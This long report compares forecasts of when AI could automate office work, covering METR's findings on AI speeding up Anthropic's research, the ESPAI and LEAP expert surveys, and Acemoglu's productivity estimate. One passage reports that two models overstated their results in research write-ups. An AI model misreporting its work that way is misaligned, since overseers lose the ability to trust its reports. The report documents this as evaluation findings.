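The doubling time relies even more on reports from Anthropic's staff. Seven months before the 4x survey, they had reported 1.25x with an earlier model. Subtracting the 1x baseline, AI's contribution rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project adjusted this to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo raised it to 5 in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. However, the 1.25x figure is a median among people picked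 for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question people were given and how long they spent answering it, which matters because the resulting number can move a forecast by a year. A survey by METR (2026) points to slower growth. Its respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that AI's contribution doubled about every seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, when Kokotajlo's inputs would give about 3.6x. The comparison is inexact because value and speed aren't the same thing, and METR suspects that even these answers are too high.

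Less subjective evidence is scarce, but some of it supports higher numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies a researcher uplift above 2x under standard economic models, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from one of two models. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain between two models of the same year, but it was measured on a single task whose result is easy to measure.

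The extrapolation also works only if AI keeps taking over the work left for people. At an uplift of 20x, that work can take at most a twentieth of the time the whole job used to take. If a programmer spends a tenth of her time finding out what colleagues want, and AI can't help with that, her uplift can never exceed 10x, even if AI does the rest instantly. The full model assumes that AI will eventually take over whatever is left.

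The three authors treated these doubts very differently in their own forecasts for the automated coder:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Their medians are just over two years apart, but the late ends of their ranges differ by forty years. Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the output of the AI 2027 model. That model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger kind of automated coder, and he chose 2030 instead. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Halstead thought the model's 70% probability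 by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, became more confident, because three methods (time horizons, uplift and the revenue of AI companies) and a comparison of real events with AI 2027 had all given him almost the same date. He judged that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. These four results are not independent evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but concede that they may still have steered towards their existing views. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

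### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI that could automate coding would still be far from able to automate accounting. The early dates for office work assume that AI will help build its own successors and so reach that point sooner. In November 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at whether this was happening.

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks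 into one score. That score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

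The 80% is a judgement that readers have to take on trust, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for the work, and disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

The public evidence is open to other interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. A one-off jump is weaker evidence about future progress than a lasting change of pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the jump alone can explain the chart only if one leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. But dprkay's version also includes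 some acceleration, so the two disagree mainly about how large the acceleration is.

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the second. Suppose each normally contributes half an order of magnitude a year, as in Aschenbrenner's count. To double the total from 1 to 2 while computing power still adds 0.5, algorithms have to add 1.5, three times their old rate. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
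2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more. Cotra's rough figure is 10 times.

This agrees with the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report, so anyone who doubts those reports has more reason to doubt METR's finding. The second step is the most fragile, because the answer depends heavily on how much experiments matter compared with labour.

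### The November update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as normal. (An overall pace of 1.9 times normal is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that, the share attributed to AI, is about 0.7.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

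So the model had failed an important test, and the authors say so. They kept it but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, and got these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing) | July or September 2027 |
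| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is probably the least reliable, because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures to which the model had assigned a low probability. The date moved later when those futures were also required to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026. The other methods agree fairly well, but they rely on data from a single company, and much of that data is self-reported or redacted.

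The group bases two forecasts on these results: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. To meet the white-collar standard, an AI must be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The group assumes that once AI does the research, improvements in everything else will follow within months.

If METR's lower figure of 1.4 were right, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.3x. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so the result would have been little surprise and weaker grounds for the revision. The case for 2027 would then rest much more on trends the group already knew about in August.

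### AI doing research on its own

AI models working without human researchers have done much worse in tests than one might expect from Anthropic's figures. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

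In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI in its November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

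These results are consistent with METR's report on Anthropic, which measured people and AI working together. In that report, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. An AI can make a researcher many times faster if she chooses the question, notices wrong answers and leaves the rest to the AI, but the same AI can still fail when it works alone.

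A superhuman AI researcher, however, would also have to choose the questions. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on how quickly research taste improves, and the evidence on that conflicts. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts in research taste, but on tasks whose answers can be checked. Models still fell far short of Epoch AI's training method, although it was also easy to score by measuring how well a trained model performs. Those models were older than the best ones Anthropic now uses internally, so repeating the test with the newest models, on a method they haven't seen, would provide good evidence about the 2027 date.

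## The view that full automation is decades away

Large surveys of experts give much later dates than the AI Futures Project does. In ESPAI's 2023 round, AI researchers as a group gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, and in every occupation by 2116. In spring 2026, the median forecast for AGI from LEAP's expert panel was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. All these dates depend on how the surveys worded their questions. In ESPAI, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date about 70 years later.

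### How ESPAI collects and combines answers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take its survey, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. That October it wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15%. To get more replies, AI Impacts offered payment (around $50) and sent many reminders. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong opinions about the dangers of AI would have less influence on who took part.

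Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent a question about either HLMI (every task) or FAOL (every occupation), and used 1,714 answers to the first and 774 to the second. They also randomized the form of the question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event having happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

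With either form, each respondent's answers give three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's pairs, then averaged the probabilities across respondents for each year.

A former employee of AI Impacts lists the dates from the first three rounds in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
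|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the year when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The FAOL date has been much less steady, moving 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' title for the 2024 round, which had 1,580 respondents, ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again.

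Part of the instability in the FAOL date comes from the fitting and averaging. Respondents' raw answers changed more gradually. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round's median answers for full automation as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for an even chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Respondents who got the same form of question in 2023 gave medians of 40, 70 and 100 years. In calendar years, the even chance moved from 2116 to 2093, and the 10% chance moved only from 2066 to 2063.

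### Why tasks and occupations give such different dates

Respondents put HLMI about 70 years before FAOL, although by the survey's definitions it should not come first. An occupation is a large and complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect humanity to have machines that are better at everything and "effectively sit on that for several generations".

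No one person need have believed this, since different people answered the two questions. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI. The gap must come from how they understood the questions, or from what they read just before answering.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If many respondents expected a war or a pandemic to hold AI back, they might have allowed for it only in their FAOL answers. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives two reasons to doubt this: the disruption would have to delay AI by decades, which COVID did not, and respondents would have had to read the wording more closely than most people do.

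Respondents may also have answered the FAOL question by estimating when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction to think only of feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasts, where they describe the FAOL estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If respondents read the question that way too, they expect people to go on being hired for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better.

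Some respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified, such as matching a bank statement against a ledger. An accountant's occupation also includes duties that nobody has written down, like knowing which branch manager's explanation to believe. Other respondents may have thought of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical, in which case the gap reflects strong pessimism about robotics.

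The preceding questions probably also contributed to later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Before the HLMI question, people estimated dates for a few tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Before the FAOL question, they estimated dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The dates for surgeon and AI researcher were later than those for all 39 tasks. People who had just thought about surgeons probably pictured harder work when asked about "all occupations" than people who had just thought about laundry did when asked about "all tasks".

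The former employee's best guess is that the explanation lies in what people imagine a task to be, and other survey answers fit this. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, or about 2042. They expected the occupation of AI researcher to be automated later than the most distant task on the list, which they expected in about 2050. So they saw at least eight years between writing the papers and doing the job, in the field they know best. This suggests that they didn't treat a job as just a collection of tasks, though it doesn't account for 70 years.

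The 2047 date could therefore be too early for office work if respondents had narrow tasks in mind, and 2116 could be far too late if they were thinking of surgery. The former employee would round 2116 to "maybe never", and says the gap between the two dates makes it unclear whether the median AI researcher expects AGI in the foreseeable future.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question matters too, though less. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

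| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

People asked how long it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically said 20 years. People asked for the probability of HLMI at set times typically said 30% for 20 years from now and 50% for 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two forms of the question put the even chance 17 and 34 years away, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and 2047 is a compromise between the two.

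A possible explanation is that asking *when* something will reach a 90% chance assumes it will happen, whereas sceptics can answer zero when asked *how likely* it is. Many did, and zero was the median answer for full automation within ten years.

The low answers create another problem for the 2116 estimate. Half of the FAOL respondents gave no forecast beyond 2073, 50 years out, and their median probability for that year was 10%. After 2073, their fitted curves depend on the shape of a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100% eventually. The result therefore could not reflect a researcher's view that some occupations will never be automatable.

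### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations. He also took the median respondent's probability for each year in place of the average, and used flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points. The combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073:

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
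|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 illustrates the effect of averaging. If one respondent in five thinks full automation will practically never happen, the average probability can't pass 80%, however certain the other four are. The median passes 80% as soon as more than half of the respondents do. Because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the remaining answers are, it avoids a date as distant as 2843, but it also loses some information about respondents' doubt.

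Changing the curves made little difference overall, although the old ones had obvious faults. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from the other two choices. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is. It would be a mistake to treat 2073 as a corrected version of 2047. If "tasks" and "occupations" meant different things to respondents, the combined date falls between two events and is a forecast of neither. It is mainly useful as a warning against quoting only the HLMI figure, which Adamczewski finds most people do.

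More usefully, he shows how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. The probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Hardly any respondents gave a figure close to the average of around 50% for those years, which combines the answers of people who think full automation will have been feasible for some time with those of people who think it will still be out of reach. The respondents may not realise how far apart they are, since only 10% thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

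Adamczewski recommends dropping the single year and giving two points on the curve: unlikely (20%) by 2048, probable (80%) by 2103.

### LEAP's forecast

Unlike ESPAI, LEAP surveys a standing panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists) every month, so it can see whether they change their minds. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. LEAP asked the AGI question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

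Its definition removes some of the ambiguity in ESPAI. It excludes physical work, so it doesn't depend on robotics. It also sets a numerical bar (the 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of the tasks in every office occupation) and limits the cost to five times that of human labour.

The word "every" is the strictest part of that definition. If AI could do every office occupation except one by 2035, and could do the last, say hostage negotiation, only in 2050, AGI by this definition would arrive fifteen years after AI became able to do nearly all office work. The bar is also high within each occupation. Many employers would accept a system as good as their average accountant, who is well below the 90th percentile. In other respects the definition is lenient, since a system could fail at a tenth of the job and cost far more than the person, in which case few firms would want it. On balance,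 though, the LEAP date is probably later than the date at which AI could do *most* office work.

The experts' median year for AGI is 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Without that condition, their median is in the late 2050s, and their chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. Like the experts, the superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it does. If their probabilities rise at about the same rate as the experts', their unconditional median is around the mid-2050s.

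Sums like these multiply two separate medians, and an invented panel of three shows how far off the result can be:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year, if it comes | Chance by 2050, if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2070 | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 2040 | 65% | 52% |
| C | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's, and combining them gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the median of the three experts' actual forecasts is 25%. With other sets of answers, combining the medians could give a figure that is too low. The years for the experts' 25% and 75% chances, 2039 and 2065, don't resolve this uncertainty because they don't show how far individual panellists differ from one another.

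Even so, LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project clearly disagree about the technology. The Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its standard is stricter than LEAP's, since it requires AI to beat the *best* human experts at virtually everything. LEAP's experts put the overall chance that AI will meet their easier standard at only about 20%, and that is for a date eleven years later.

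They still expect AI to matter in the meantime. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank in 2040 among technologies by effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, a "technology of the century", and another 35% that it would rank higher, alongside agriculture or the rise of humans. The superforecasters' probabilities were nearly the same, and both groups had raised their estimates over the previous nine months. A panellist can therefore think that AI will probably transform society by 2040 but still be unable to do at least one office occupation.

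### Where the respondents expect difficulty

The surveys' other answers help explain why the dates are late. When ESPAI asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, many of the answers were office jobs. The most common kind of answer was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field, with 91 mentions, followed by scientists (77), healthcare practitioners (56), managers (49) and people in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media (39).

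This is close to the reverse of the order in the AI Futures Project's model, where AI automates coding first, then AI research, and then everything else within months. If programming and research are among the last things AI can do, it can't speed up its own development much until late in the process, and the forecast gets longer by the years that the model saves through faster research. The respondents may be right about their own work, since they know its hard parts better than outsiders do, but people in most trades probably also find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's job than their own.

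Another ESPAI question, which bears on the same mechanism, asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if there had been only half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have had the largest effect, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have had the smallest. If they are right, adding millions of AI researchers would probably bring only a modest gain. The evidence is weak, because so many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

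LEAP's panel seems to expect a slowdown even in software, where AI has advanced fastest. When the April survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's original estimate of the trend. If that pace continued, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert thought there would be an even chance of reaching eight hours only by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Caution explains part of the difference, since a forecaster who sees some risk of a long stall will give a later median date than the trend does. Still, forecasters who expect software progress to fall this far behind its trend will naturally put AGI decades away.

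A reader of *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that automating all tasks amounts to AI taking over, because it includes automating management, politics and strategy. People who think of AI as a tool may give the latest dates to avoid considering that. This would help explain why so many respondents put the probability of FAOL near zero even for 2100, though the survey doesn't test it.

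### How much weight the surveys can bear

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". It adds that individual answers vary so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. It still defends using the forecasts, because policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. Where no trustworthy model exists, it argues, the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

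LEAP gives a partial check on this objection, because superforecasters do have a record of accuracy, and they too arrived at a date in the middle of the century. The exact match between their 2047 for AGI and ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI is a coincidence, given that HLMI includes physical work and the surveys are two and a half years apart. But lack of forecasting skill can't be the whole reason for late dates if skilled forecasters give them as well. (Their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years, and it may not carry over to a question about 2047.)

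A response rate of 15% could also bias the results. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that a survey of similar size had a response rate of only 4%, that 95% of those who answered any question finished, and that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else for the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad.

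That reply is mainly about the survey's questions on risk. The most relevant evidence on dates is that people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this alone would probably have made the survey's date slightly earlier.

The age of the surveys is a bigger problem. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the October 2023 round was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, when prediction markets and forecasts based on computing trends pointed to the 2030s. Its respondents had seen GPT-4, but no model that reasons at length before answering and no agent that could reliably do an hour's work. The forecast date for HLMI had already moved thirteen years earlier in one eventful year, so it could have moved a long way again in the next three.

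AI Impacts' remedy, explained in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is to repeat the survey with almost the same questions so that any change of opinion shows up. But the results come slowly. In October 2025, AI Impacts was still promising the 2024 results "soon". LEAP's monthly surveys are much faster, but even they can fall behind. Before the spring wave had closed, METR published a figure for Claude Mythos that almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The LEAP panel also gave its AGI dates six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to revise its own AGI dates.

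Unlike ESPAI's respondents, LEAP's panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be earlier or later than when it first exists. The Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that the survey had asked experts to predict how panellists would vote on which scenario had come about. Someone could think rapid progress very unlikely and still expect a quarter of the panel to believe it had happened. The Institute corrected its wording, and its report on the spring wave states the majority condition explicitly.

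The condition gives the forecast a rule for settling it, which Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" lacked. But no test covers 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, so panellists will have to judge from partial evidence. If they are as divided then as AI researchers are now, the vote could come years after the first system meets the definition.

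## The view that work will change gradually however fast AI improves

Some economists and computer scientists think AI will take decades to change office work, however good the models become, because of the steps each employer has to complete first. An accountant's employer, for example, has to try the system, integrate it with the company's other software, decide who checks its work and persuade the auditor to accept the result.

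Tawil calls this group "the patient" and includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In Tawil's summary, they expect it to be more than ten years before AI completes many work tasks reliably, because organisations change slowly and because AI is brittle, copes badly with unusual cases and doesn't learn on the job. Better models could fix these weaknesses in AI but would not make organisations change any faster.

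### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

He uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. When a task becomes cheaper to do, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the fraction of its cost saved. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a fifth, productivity rises by 0.2%. For AI as a whole, Acemoglu needed three numbers, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* lists:

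- About 20% of US job tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up.
- About 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating within ten years.
- AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task.

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of all tasks (20% × 23%), the source of the "5% within a decade" that Suleyman shared in October. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so a 27% saving on labour cuts their total cost by about 14.3%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives 0.66%.

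Other inputs give these results:

| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Labour cost saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 23% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

No single change makes the gain large, but the inputs multiply, so changing all three raises it fifteenfold. In the last row AI takes over 32% of all work, which is roughly what Suleyman's forecast for knowledge workers would amount to if firms acted on it within ten years. A gain of 10% is about 1% a year, enough to roughly double the recent growth of US productivity. (Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so the 10% is a rough figure.)

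Two of the inputs rest on models from 2023 or earlier, none of which could operate a computer. Researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania estimated the 20% figure in 2023 by judging which tasks a language model like GPT-4 could help people do in half the time. The 27% figure is an average from experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers with the help of early chatbots.

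The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, and the share of office tasks worth automating could be much higher. A bakery that wants a camera to check its loaves may have to pay for its own system, and many such systems would never earn back their cost. A language model's developer can spread the cost over millions of customers. Of the inputs in the table, the 23% also has the largest effect on its own.

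Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is, if anything, too high. The early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on work that depends heavily on context. Allowing for this, he lowers his estimate to about 0.5%. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years", he told MIT, though he also called the figure disappointing.

The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. For example, his total includes little or nothing for new kinds of product or faster scientific discovery. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models keep speeding up research, those omissions could matter more than any of his three inputs. They matter less for office jobs, because discovering a new drug doesn't automate bookkeeping. For jobs,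 the most useful part of the calculation is the 4.6%, which depends mainly on how many tasks firms will find worth automating.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton make a broader argument and give no single number. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and will transform the economy over decades, as did electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies.

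The essay separates four stages:

1. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into products that people and businesses can use.
3. Adoption is the decision to use a product.
4. Diffusion is the slower change in working methods, organisations, laws and habits that lets people get the full benefit.

The benchmarks and time horizons behind the earliest dates measure only the first stage and part of the second. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption progresses differently from capability because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

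Factory electrification is the standard historical example, mainly because of the economist Paul David's work. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept driving every machine through the same shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the factory around the flow of work, but this required new buildings and managers who knew how to run them.

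An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft her emails is like the owner who replaced only the steam engine. The equivalent of the new factory might be accounts that update automatically every night, so that nobody has to close the books at the end of the month. For this, the garden centres would need their suppliers to send invoices the system can read and their bank to give it access. The auditor would have to develop a new way of checking them.

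Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, by deciding what it should do and checking what it did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answers the question about the role of labour with "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." The essay describes what he and Kapoor see as the median outcome, but they haven't tried to attach probabilities to it, so it can't be scored the way LEAP's forecasts can.

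Their argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Even if METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, for example, that doesn't change a hospital's procurement rules. They also concede that technical progress is fairly predictable. They call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 technical forecasts for the years to 2026 "eerily accurate", but say that his forecasts of the social effects mostly got the direction wrong. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it fits their claim that knowing AI's capabilities is little help in predicting how people will use it.

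The blog post *Lab vs. Life* identifies a more technical disagreement with AI 2027. In that scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think developers need to see their products fail in real use before they can improve them much further. Both patterns have precedents. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while Waymo's cars needed years on public roads because no simulation contained everything that happens there. Programming is partly like chess, since a computer can run the code and test it. If an accountant's work is more like driving, slow adoption would also slow AI's improvement, because developers would see too few of the mistakes that matter.

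In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani in announcing a research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capability does. But they concede that advanced AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which they plan to measure. Their main reservation is a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones.

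They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Clinical trials may well be the bottleneck for new medicines, they say, but the next question is how to make trials faster. This makes their forecast of "decades" less firm than it first appears, because it is partly a prediction that people will be slow to remove bottlenecks. A government that wanted AI in its tax office by 2029 could speed up adoption by rewriting its rules, even if the models did not improve.

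The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects to the name. It interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards something very much like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. If so, the disagreement with the earlier forecasts is about speed, and on this view office workers have more time to adapt but may still be replaced eventually.

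### Metaculus's employment forecasts

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can submit probability forecasts and receive a score for accuracy. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts numbers on the change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in words. Its median forecasts for total US employment, compared with 2025, are:

| Year | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% |
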